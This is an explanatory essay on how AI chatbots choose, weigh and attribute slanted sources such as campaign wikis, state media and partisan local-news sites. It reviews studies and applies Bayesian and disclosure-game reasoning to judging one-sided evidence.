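FDD is also an advocate. It urges AI companies in the memo to rank state-controlled media lower, and its own experts decided which outlets were state-aligned. They included Al Jazeera, citing Qatari government funding and the ruling family's role in running it, but not the BBC, which they considered editorially independent. Most of the 57% depends on this decision, because the chatbots cited Al Jazeera 52% of the time. About two-thirds of the questions were also deliberately slanted. The memo is useful evidence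 that chatbots often cite Al Jazeera on these conflicts, but weaker evidence of how often they cite propaganda.

The *Financial Times* has a paywall, yet it received 7.0% of the news citations by OpenAI's models in Yang's data, so open access can't be the whole explanation either. OpenAI had a licensing deal with the newspaper, which may have given its models access that others lacked. A volunteer wiki doesn't need such a deal, but being free gives it less of an advantage over competitors that have one.

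These explanations could all be correct. Flooding puts more of a publisher's pages in the index, paywalls and blocks remove competitors, and in a data void there were few competitors to begin with. To separate these effects, researchers could choose obscure subjects on which chatbots cite a slanted site, then publish a well-sourced page about a random half of those subjects. If chatbots then cited the slanted site less often on that half, that would support the data-void explanation. Blocking chatbots from some of the new pages would test the effect of access.

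### When the subject is an obscure product

Many technology harms probably fall into data voids, which are topics that few web pages cover. Suppose a chatbot reads ten pages before it answers. Thousands of pages discuss a popular phone, so a campaign wiki may never be among the ten. If only four pages discuss a thermostat's lost feature and the wiki is one of them, the chatbot can read all four, however poorly the wiki ranks.

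Alyukov and colleagues think that ordinary users seldom see Pravda's claims because this takes a very specific question, a poorly covered subject and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards all at once. The shopper's question meets the first two conditions without anyone trying to mislead the chatbot. The third hardly applies, since a developer has no reason to block a consumer wiki as a known source of disinformation. Advocacy pages may therefore turn up far more often in answers about obscure products than the 8% figure for Pravda suggests, though nobody has tested this.

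Other outlets may ignore a Pravda story because the event never happened, but they may ignore a thermostat update because it affected few people. A lack of other coverage is therefore much weaker evidence against the wiki's entry than against Pravda's story. But it also means that nobody has checked the entry independently.

Manufacturers can also fill a data void. If the wiki had no entry, the only pages about the change might be the company's support notice and a few shop pages that repeat its wording, and an answer based on them would be just as one-sided. ChatGPT often cites providers' own sites, which suggests that this may be the more common problem, at least in its answers.

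Finding too little relevant material in a search can also make a chatbot's answers less accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots gave fewer citations and less accurate answers in Hindi, and suggests this as an explanation. Across the six models it tested, citing more often was not significantly associated with accuracy, but six models are too few to detect a modest link.

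Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines show a warning when a query falls into a data void and pass that warning to the chatbots that use their results. In the thermostat example, the warning could include the number of independent publishers the search found. The chatbot could then tell the shopper that its account of the change comes from one campaign wiki and the manufacturer.

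## Does a model notice a source's slant, or repeat it?

When a chatbot answers a question about the thermostat, its input may include the wiki's entry, the manufacturer's notice and a short news report. The wiki's name can change how much weight the chatbot gives its claims, and the chatbot may repeat the wiki's wording without saying that campaigners wrote the entry. Researchers have tested these effects with newspapers, government agencies, political sites and invented sources, with uneven results. Popular chatbots now reject most of the foreign propaganda that testers ask them about, but they almost never mention that a site posing as a local newspaper is partisan.

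### How much the name counts

Source preference is a model's tendency to favour a statement because of who supposedly made it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured it in 13 open models with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. They started with descriptions of 373 invented people, buildings, products and other things, and built 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on a single fact, such as a date of birth. A model read both tables and had to choose between the two versions of the fact. The researchers then named a source for each table and measured how far the model's answer moved:

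source preference = probability of version A with sources named − probability of version A without them

If a model gave version A a probability of 50% at first, and 65% when A was attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency would be 15 percentage points. The researchers made up the sources too, so no model could have learned in training which were reliable. Models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

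All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked as having none. Government agencies came first in the overall ranking, followed by newspapers and then individuals. Eleven of the models ranked government agencies and newspapers above named people and social media users. The models also favoured sources with a larger circulation or more followers.

Some of this is sensible, because the agencies suited the subject. A civil registry might be the source for a date of birth, for example, and a registry is more likely than a stranger to know one. But the newspapers had no track record. The researchers made up their names by adding invented places to common patterns such as "Herald", and a name like that was enough for most models to favor the source over an individual.

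The study didn't cover campaign groups, companies or wikis, and a model might treat "Consumer Rights Wiki" either as an institution or as a group of strangers. The models also answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, and read plain tables with no writing style. A chatbot that reasons about its sources could behave differently.

Still, it is worrying that most models usually chose a version even when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and nothing in the tables showed which version was right. If the wiki and the manufacturer give different dates for the thermostat's update, a model might give the shopper one date and not mention the disagreement.

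Real outlets' names matter too. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used 3,855 events from AllSides, which presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, had to choose one of the three articles for each event and explain the choice. The researchers showed the outlets' names in some rounds, hid them in others, and swapped them in others, so that a right-leaning article might carry a left-leaning outlet's name.

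Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and their choices tended to follow the outlet's name, so a right-leaning article did better under a left-leaning or centrist name. The smaller models had much weaker preferences. The experiment didn't test which claims a model accepts, but its choice of articles matters when a chatbot has read ten pages and will cite three. A researcher could test whether a chatbot trusts the wiki less because of its name alone by putting a newspaper's name on the thermostat entry and seeing whether the answer changes.

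Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. A specific instruction worked better in another of the experiments, where models chose among Amazon sellers. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Telling a model to compare a campaign's account with the company's own notice may therefore work better than telling it to be neutral, though finding the lowest price is a much simpler task.

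Asking a model about a source is a poor way to find out how it will use it. Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a clear preference for one source became a clear preference for the other. A chatbot might call the wiki unreliable when asked and still rely on it in an answer about thermostats.

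### Copies can outweigh the source

A model's preference for institutions is fragile. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency, the highest source in their ranking, against social media users, the lowest, and gave the users' version extra support in different ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
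| One table that named both users | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |

When the social media table appeared twice, every model switched to its version, even if both copies came from the same user. When a single table named two users, the models stayed with the government's version. By ordinary standards of evidence this is backwards, because a second source should add support and a repeat of the first should not. Most models even favoured a repeated claim with no source over a sourced claim that appeared once.

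This matters for wikis because other sites copy them. Even if a training corpus keeps only one copy of an entry, a search may return the original, a mirror and a blog post that pastes in its main paragraph. If the manufacturer's notice is the fourth page and gives a different date, the chatbot could give the wiki's date because it appears three times. Citing both a court filing and a company notice might influence the chatbot much less than this repetition, although those citations are a far better reason to believe the entry.

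Companies can benefit in the same way. Shops and trade sites often reprint a manufacturer's announcement word for word, and a company can usually get its text onto more sites than a volunteer group can. The bias favours whoever's text is copied most, so it could make an answer about the thermostat too harsh or too kind.

Schuster and colleagues first tried to fix this by instructing the models to identify and assess the sources behind each version and not to let repetition influence the choice. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

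They then retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy to match its answers. The teacher always read each pair of tables without repetition. The second copy sometimes read the same pair with one table repeated, but still had to give the answer the teacher gave without the repetition. Training reduced this quantity:

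loss = 0.2 × (gap from the teacher when nothing repeats) + 0.8 × (gap from the teacher when a table repeats)

The first term keeps the model's existing source preferences, and the second teaches it to ignore copies. The researchers trained the model on 1,500 pairs with newspapers and named people as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also added a prompt about considering the sources. In tests that set a government agency's claim against one with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the preference for the agency fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

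This is promising, but the copies in the experiment were identical tables. Real copies of a wiki entry have different headings, and some are paraphrases. The researchers don't know whether the training would work on those. A search tool could also delete duplicates before the model reads them, but like the filters for training data, it might keep an outdated mirror instead of the corrected original.

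### What happens to the wording

Models can follow a retrieved page very closely. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-level scale. The researchers scored how well the models' ratings matched PolitiFact's, from 0 to 1. Standard models without retrieved text scored about 0.1 to 0.3. When given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best models reached about 0.9.

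Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by copying it, and the researchers had told the models to use the most relevant summaries. The experiment therefore measured how well models follow a page as much as how well they check facts. Following a page helps if the page is right. But if the wiki's entry ended with a verdict that the company had deceived its customers, a chatbot might adopt that verdict just as readily, though the researchers did not test this.

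Summaries also usually keep the tone of the original text. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases.

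Most of the changes in tone were small. In the interviews, they were mainly between negative and neutral, and every model softened negative interviews more often than it made neutral ones negative. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Very few summaries reversed the tone completely, with at most 2.2% going from negative to positive. A summary of a critical wiki entry would probably still be critical, though perhaps milder.

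These models belong to the GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Phi-3 families, which are old and mostly small. Sentiment is also a crude measure of framing. "The company ended support" and "the company crippled the device" could both count as negative, but only the second is an accusation. A milder summary can also be less accurate. One remedy Alessa and colleagues tried made negative words less likely as the model wrote. On a page about a feature that customers lost, this could hide the main fact.

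Summaries also tended to resemble the beginning of a text more than the middle or the end. The difference exceeded the researchers' threshold in only about 6% of cases, but it could affect a wiki entry that opens with what the company did and reports the company's reply further down. The chatbot's summary could then give the reply less weight than the entry did, when the wiki had already selected what to include.

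Models can also add framing. In *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), Pastorino and Moosavi studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. One article was about a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The human summary just reported this finding, while one system wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

Three language models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning that its wording or emphasis pushed the reader towards one interpretation. Experts then labelled 320 of the summaries themselves. They agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed as not framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the rates for each system:

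framing rate = 0.778 × share labelled framed + 0.163 × share labelled not framed

By this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of their summaries on health and science. Nearly all the larger models framed more than people did on political news, and many did on health and science. Models trained on the human-written summaries in this collection framed less than the same models without that training, which suggests that developers can teach a plainer style. The systems tested are older ones, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude.

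The comparison was between two summaries, not a summary and its source, so it can't show how much of the framing came from the BBC. For the shopper, a harsh word in the answer isn't proof that the wiki used it, because the model may have produced it from a neutral incident page.

A researcher could measure how much slant a page passes on by adapting the training experiment outlined earlier. The chatbot would read a version of the thermostat entry that uses the campaign's vocabulary, uses the company's, or omits the company's refund offer, and the researcher would compare the answers.

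### When the slant is in the question

Some slant comes from the user's wording. A shopper who learned about the thermostat from the wiki might ask why the company crippled it, while one who read only the manufacturer's notice might ask why support ended. If the first shopper gets a harsher answer, the cause may be the wording of the question rather than any page the chatbot read.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing the Narrative* with ten models and ten political subjects in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that asked the same thing in the vocabulary of opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and placed each answer on a five-point scale of political stance. Answers to the two wordings differed by 0.74 points on average, each shifted towards the side whose words the question used.

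Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the seven open models' answers supported in 16.9% of pairs. The rate was 24.0% for multiple-choice questions and 9.8% when the models answered in their own words, which is closer to how people use chatbots. For three commercial models, the rate was 7.3% for multiple-choice questions and 1.2% for answers in their own words. Their multiple-choice rates ranged from at most 0.9% each for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 20.9% for GPT-6 Luna.

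The researchers also tried questions containing an assumption that favoured one side. On immigration, one question mentioned pressure on public services and another mentioned economic growth. This moved the answers 1.14 points apart, more than changing the vocabulary did. Both assumptions might be true, so this test resembles selection, while the vocabulary test resembles framing. The result may be a hint that a one-sided choice of facts affects an answer more than loaded words do. The comparison is rough because the questions with assumptions differed in more than one respect. Also, a model that accepts a true assumption isn't necessarily taking sides.

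None of this slant came from retrieved pages, so these figures don't measure how strongly a wiki entry would influence an answer. They do matter for anyone who audits chatbots, because if the test question uses the campaign's vocabulary, the auditor can't tell whether the chatbot took those words from the question or from the wiki.

### Does the answer say who is speaking?

Readers can allow for a slant only after they learn whose it is. In-text attribution means naming who makes a claim in the sentence itself, not only in a link or note. NewsGuard examined a closely related question in an audit its analysts published in *POLITICO Magazine* on 25 September 2026. They gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning.

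According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 chatbot answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan news site. Only one of those 81 included a note that a site it cited was partisan. In 7.7% of all the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of prompts, those rates are 7 and 17 answers out of 24, so the ranking of the chatbots is less certain than it looks from the percentages. NewsGuard also chose the sites involved in the prompts, so the 48.2% doesn't measure how often such sites turn up in answers to ordinary election questions.

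Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in the period, which may explain the gap even if the models have no political preference.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it sells ratings of news sources, including for display inside chatbots. Its staff also decided which sites to call partisan. But some of the sites' ownership was already public. In August, a local newspaper, the *Juneau Independent*, had reported that a Republican-aligned group called One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator and that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent. A chatbot could have found that report and told users about it. The chatbots also labeled the sites so rarely that a few disputed classifications wouldn't change the conclusion.

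An NPR test gave a similar result for citations. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT used sites of unknown origin in its answers about key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of the total. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. ChatGPT cited the site when ranking McCann first among candidates who care about affordability.

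NPR couldn't find out who ran these sites, so a chatbot could hardly have named the owner. It could have said that the site covers only one candidate, which is clear from its list of stories. Looking at what else a source publishes is sometimes enough to label it, but a chatbot that has fetched a single article hasn't seen the rest of the site.

The experiments on source preference suggest one reason such sites succeed. In Schuster and colleagues' study, an invented newspaper's name was enough to give a claim more weight, and most models slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject. The name "Kalamazoo Beacon" has both advantages on stories about Kalamazoo. Khan and colleagues warn that models also treat similar-looking names as the same source, which would help impersonators. This has apparently happened with foreign propaganda. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*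 (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes.

A campaign wiki differs from these sites because it doesn't hide its purpose. The Consumer Rights Wiki publishes a mission statement, and its name, unlike "The Alaska Navigator", gives readers some idea of its point of view. A chatbot that names the wiki therefore gives the shopper useful information, even if it doesn't add that the wiki's owner campaigns for new laws. But the mission statement is on a different page from the thermostat entry, so the chatbot may have as little information about the publisher as the shopper does. Someone still has to label the wiki as an advocacy source, though that should be easier than labeling a disguised one.

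### Rejecting a falsehood is a different task

Chatbots did much better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one along the lines of "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in mid-July.

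The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, for instance, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed the Ukrainians. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot that got the question pointed out the mistake.

An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. NPR used a looser standard when it compared chatbots with search engines. A chatbot passed if its answer challenged the story at all, and a search engine passed if at least one relevant link on the first page of results didn't repeat the story uncritically. By that standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, and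 Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories it summarised.

Google objected that the questions were rare and didn't represent normal use. NewsGuard also supplied the fact-checks that NPR used to judge the answers, so it was a partner in both audits. But its commercial interest can't easily explain both results, since a company that sells source ratings gains little from a finding that chatbots handle propaganda well.

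The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. To reject the monastery story, a chatbot needs only a reliable page that contradicts it, and it is likely to check the claim because the question contains it. But McCann may well have published a detailed plan on affordability, in which case the Beacon's story would be accurate and no page would contradict it. The problem is that the site reports on one candidate and ignores the opponents, which the chatbot can discover only by looking into the publisher. The voter didn't ask about the publisher, and the chatbot used the story to support its answer to a different question.

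The August test and the September audit also scored answers differently. In the August test, an answer could count as a debunking without naming anyone, as long as it correctly explained why the story was false. In the September audit, an answer could be entirely accurate and still leave the reader unaware that a cited site was partisan. A model's score on one therefore doesn't predict its score on the other.

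Chatbots can describe a source's allegiance when something prompts them to. In the August test, the researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. Chatbots may examine the source mainly when the claim looks doubtful, which would explain why they so rarely label true stories on partisan sites. Testers could check this guess by asking the same chatbot about true and false stories from the same site.

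Attribution doesn't help if it is wrong or comes too late. When the testers asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it, and the claim came from a video imitating the magazine's reports. Crediting a false story to a source more trustworthy than its real author can make it more convincing. Meta AI also didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

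There is also some evidence that slanted pages make answers worse. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The pages may have misled it, but it is equally possible that some stories had received little independent coverage, so Claude found more state-aligned pages and fewer corrections. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper that found AI tools less accurate where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. That finding fits the data-void explanation that Alyukov and colleagues gave for citations of the Pravda network.

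An entry in a campaign wiki could be false, or it could be true but incomplete. If a contributor invented the thermostat's lost feature, the manufacturer's release notes might contradict the entry, and the August results give some reason to hope that a chatbot would notice. But the wiki requires evidence for what a company did, so a typical entry is more likely to be true but incomplete. It might report the lost feature correctly but omit the refund. Fact-checking sites probably haven't examined a story about one thermostat, and the chatbot may have no reason to look into the wiki's owner.

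Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually improve on a first answer if the user asks them to look again at the evidence and the sources. The shopper's most useful follow-up about the thermostat would be to ask who publishes each page and what the company says happened.

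## What can be inferred from a source that selects its evidence?

A source that reports only one side's facts can still be strong evidence that the events it reports took place. It is much weaker evidence about what it leaves out and about how common such events are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why. It is easiest to apply to sources in terms of odds:

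odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of the report if the claim is false.

### One report from a campaigner

Suppose a chatbot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the manufacturer removed a feature from thermostats people had already bought. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A careful campaign wiki would report a real removal with probability 0.9. If there had been no removal, the wiki would still report one with probability 0.05, perhaps because a contributor mistook a fault for a policy. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so an entry raises the odds to 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.82.

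A carelessly edited wiki might catch as many real removals but report a false one with probability 0.3. Its ratio is only 3, and the probability that the feature was removed rises to about 0.43. The chatbot should treat the feature as slightly more likely than not to still be there, despite the entry. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured either probability for a real campaign wiki.

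The publisher's motive matters only if it changes one of the two probabilities in the formula. How much the source covers doesn't matter. A newspaper that would report a real removal with probability 0.09 and a false one with probability 0.005 also has a ratio of 18, so its report deserves as much weight as the careful wiki's, even though it would miss most removals. For the same reason, a wiki that reports only the true events that embarrass companies is no less believable about those events.

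False reports matter far more here than missed removals. Halving the careful wiki's false reports would double its ratio from 18 to 36 and raise the probability to 0.9, while covering every real removal would raise the ratio only to 20.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If the entry made a more surprising claim, such as that the manufacturer knowingly shipped thermostats that catch fire, the chatbot might start at 0.02, and the same careful wiki would raise that only to about 0.27.

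### Silence and long lists

If the wiki's contributors never report refunds, an entry is equally likely to omit one whether or not the company offered it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the omission gives the chatbot no evidence about refunds. If contributors would mention a real refund 60% of the time, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 1, which lowers the probability of a refund from 0.5 to 0.29. The Consumer Rights Wiki's incident pages are supposed to cover the company's response, so the omission is probably some evidence that the company didn't offer a refund.

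The manufacturer's silence should be stronger evidence that there was no refund, because a company that gives refunds usually wants people to know. If it would fail to mention a refund only 5% of the time, its silence lowers the probability of one from 0.5 to below 0.05. But companies can be less forthcoming than that. For example, Bose didn't mention its discount code when What Hi-Fi? asked for comment.

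It is harder to interpret a list of cases that someone has selected. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and tells you only that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer is that the probability that the coin favours heads "could be almost anything", because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Bayes' rule gives very different results for three possible methods:

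| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked three flips in advance and reported the results | 8 | 0.89 |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| Reports every head | 1/16 | 0.06 |

A campaigner's list of incidents often resembles the second row. Suppose the wiki accurately lists ten occasions on which the manufacturer removed a feature, and the contributor stopped at ten. The shopper wants to know whether the company does this in 1% or 5% of its software updates. If it has issued 200 updates, a company with the 5% rate would have at least ten removals about 55% of the time, and one with the 1% rate would almost never have that many. The likelihood ratio is more than 10,000, so the list is nearly conclusive evidence for the 5% rate. If the company has issued 2,000 updates, it would almost certainly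 have at least ten removals at either rate, and the ratio is about 1. The list is therefore nearly useless to a reader who doesn't know the number of updates.

You can also learn something from where a source's list of evidence ends. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky considers a clever arguer who is paid to persuade you that a box contains a diamond, and who must state only facts but can choose which ones. Your confidence should rise with each point, then drop sharply when the arguer concludes, because you know there are no more points. If a determined campaigner has investigated a manufacturer for years and found only one minor complaint, that is some evidence in the manufacturer's favour. A short page on a volunteer wiki is weaker evidence, because it may just be unfinished.

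Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any evidence you dislike. People who follow a dispute closely usually know their own side's best arguments already, so an opponent's one-sided case gives them no reason to assume there are more. Someone hearing one side of an argument for the first time should be much more careful, and a chatbot with three pages on an obscure thermostat is usually in that position.

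All this assumes the reader knows roughly how the source selects its facts, and readers seldom do. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in the first comment on the essay, asking what filters are typical among doctors, lawyers, teachers and others. There may also be a deeper problem, since Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that selected evidence causes mathematical trouble for the Bayesian approach itself.

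### Copies and independent checks

Now suppose a second site also reports the removal. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses likelihood ratios to work out when agreement of this kind should make a listener more confident. For two sites, A and B, the combined ratio is

[P(A reports, if true) ÷ P(A reports, if false)] × [P(B reports, if true and A reports) ÷ P(B reports, if false and A reports)]

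If B copies everything on A, the second part is 1 ÷ 1, and the probability stays at 0.82. A chatbot that treated the copy as an independent report would multiply 18 by 18 to get a ratio of 324, and so a probability of 0.99. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when one of two conflicting tables appeared twice.

This also applies when B copies only some of A's entries. If B copies 40% of them regardless of whether they are true, the second part is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

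B adds something if it is more likely to repeat A's true reports than its false ones. B might have its own evidence, such as a thermostat that its staff tested before and after the update, or it might check A's entry against the manufacturer's release notes before repeating it. If this check lets through 90% of A's true reports and 30% of its false ones, the second part is 3, and the probability rises from 0.82 to 0.93. A blog that links to the wiki therefore adds more evidence than a dozen mirrors if its writer has clearly read the release notes.

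### When nobody knows how careful the source is

The chatbot probably doesn't know whether the wiki is careful. Bayesian models of testimony treat a source's reliability as a second unknown and estimate it along with the truth of the claim. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares several of these models, including influential ones by Bovens and Hartmann and by Olsson, and finds that they differ subtly in their assumptions and behaviour.

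A simple version is enough for the thermostat. If the wiki is equally likely to be careful or careless, the average probability of a false report is 0.175. The likelihood ratio is then about 5.1, so the entry raises the probability of a removal from 0.2 to 0.56.

The entry should also lower the chatbot's trust in the wiki. A careful wiki would publish an entry like this with probability 0.22, counting both true and false reports, and a careless one with probability 0.42. The probability that the wiki is careful therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.34. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) study this two-way influence between a source and its message in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. People seem to reason similarly. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, participants at first lowered their trust in a source that reported something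 unlikely.

Trusting a source less when its claims seem unlikely is reasonable if the reader's starting probability is sensible, but otherwise it can lead the reader to distrust an accurate source. A chatbot that wrongly assumed manufacturers almost never remove features would trust the wiki less for each true removal it reported. Checking some entries against other evidence can correct this mistake.

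Suppose someone checks five random entries about similarly improbable events and all five are true. This would happen much more often with a careful wiki than with a careless one, so the probability that the wiki is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.96. A new entry about the thermostat would then raise the probability of a removal to 0.79 instead of 0.56. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a non-expert has, partly because claims that only experts can assess today often become easy to check later. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, if an entry warns in October that the manufacturer will shut down a service in March, anyone can check in April whether the service was shut down.

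Even a copy can be informative when a source's reliability is uncertain. Suppose a newspaper reprints entries only from wikis it has found to be careful. The reprint shows that this wiki is one of them, which raises the probability of a removal from 0.56 to 0.82, even though the newspaper did not check this entry. This is compatible with Goldman's formula, because the newspaper is less likely to repeat false reports than true ones. Coady goes further in *When experts disagree*, arguing that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that agreement between dependent sources can add evidence. Goldman's conclusion still seems right for ordinary mirrors, which copy a wiki automatically.

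Goldman's advice is for people who can't judge the issue themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to decide between conflicting experts, assessing the issue or assessing the experts, and explains that philosophers have mostly chosen the second because experts know so much more than the rest of us. A thermostat update is often easier to judge. The chatbot may be able to open the release notes and see that the feature is gone, in which case the wiki's reliability hardly matters. But if the dispute is about whether a circuit design is dangerous, the chatbot may have to judge the sources instead.

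### When selected facts reveal the whole truth

Economists have studied sources that can hide facts but can't lie. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed when a decision maker can rely on interested parties like these. They contributed to a theory of disclosure whose surprising central result is that the source reveals everything under the right conditions. According to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), the classical argument needs a source that can share only the truth, though not necessarily all of it, and a reader who is "no fool".

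Suppose ten thermostat makers each plan to support their products for a different whole number of years, from one to ten, and can prove it. If none of them published its figure, a shopper would expect the average, 5.5 years, from each. Makers offering six years or more would gain by publishing. The shopper would then expect three years from the others, so those offering four or five would publish too. This continues until silence can only mean one year. Economists call this unraveling. Although the makers care only about sales, the shopper learns every figure just by being suspicious of makers that don't publish.

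Competition between sources can partly make up for a reader's lack of suspicion. If two publishers want readers to reach opposite conclusions and both know all the facts, each has a reason to publish whatever the other hides. The wiki would report the lost feature and the manufacturer would report the refund. Courts rely on a similar theory. Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but that real problems often have more.

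*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unraveling fails when readers don't know how much evidence a source has and the source can't prove that it has no more. Suppose each thermostat maker has a one in three chance of not having decided how long to provide support. A silent maker might then be undecided rather than hiding something. Makers planning four years or less can now stay silent, and the shopper should expect about 4.2 years of support from a maker that has published nothing. This is better than assuming 5.5, but the shopper can no longer tell a maker planning one year of support from one planning four.

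Unraveling can also fail because publishing is expensive, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this happens only if the cost outweighs the benefit of disclosure for some sources. According to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), unraveling can also fail when readers can only partly verify the information.

Readers may also not be suspicious enough of what a source leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were too trusting when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

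Adding a second source does not always help the reader either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, note that most earlier work, including Milgrom and Roberts's, assumes that competing sources have the same information. They instead give each source its own evidence and find that the effect of competition depends on costs. If publishing is costly, a source has less reason to publish when it expects another source's evidence to move the reader towards the truth anyway. Adding a source can therefore make the existing one publish less, and the reader can end up worse off even if the two sources have opposing aims.

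If sources are penalised for hiding evidence, the effect reverses, and each source discloses more when the other does. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the American road safety regulator fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A legal duty to report could therefore add official records and also make campaigners' records more useful.

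Real sources can also lie. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, model sources for which a bigger lie carries a greater reputational or legal risk. Adding a source with the opposite bias helps the reader if that risk is high enough for the added source. If the risk is low, the second source can restrain the first but also introduce distortions of its own. A very sceptical reader may do better with one biased source than with two. With three or more sources, truthful reporting is possible if a single outlier can't overturn what the others agree on.

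### Do the conditions hold for wikis and companies?

Inferences from a source that selects its evidence are most reliable in large, public disputes. If a major phone maker disables a feature, reporters, regulators and rival companies will look into it, the maker will reply, and lawyers may force it to hand over documents. A reader who compares the two sides' accounts has a good chance of finding the important facts.

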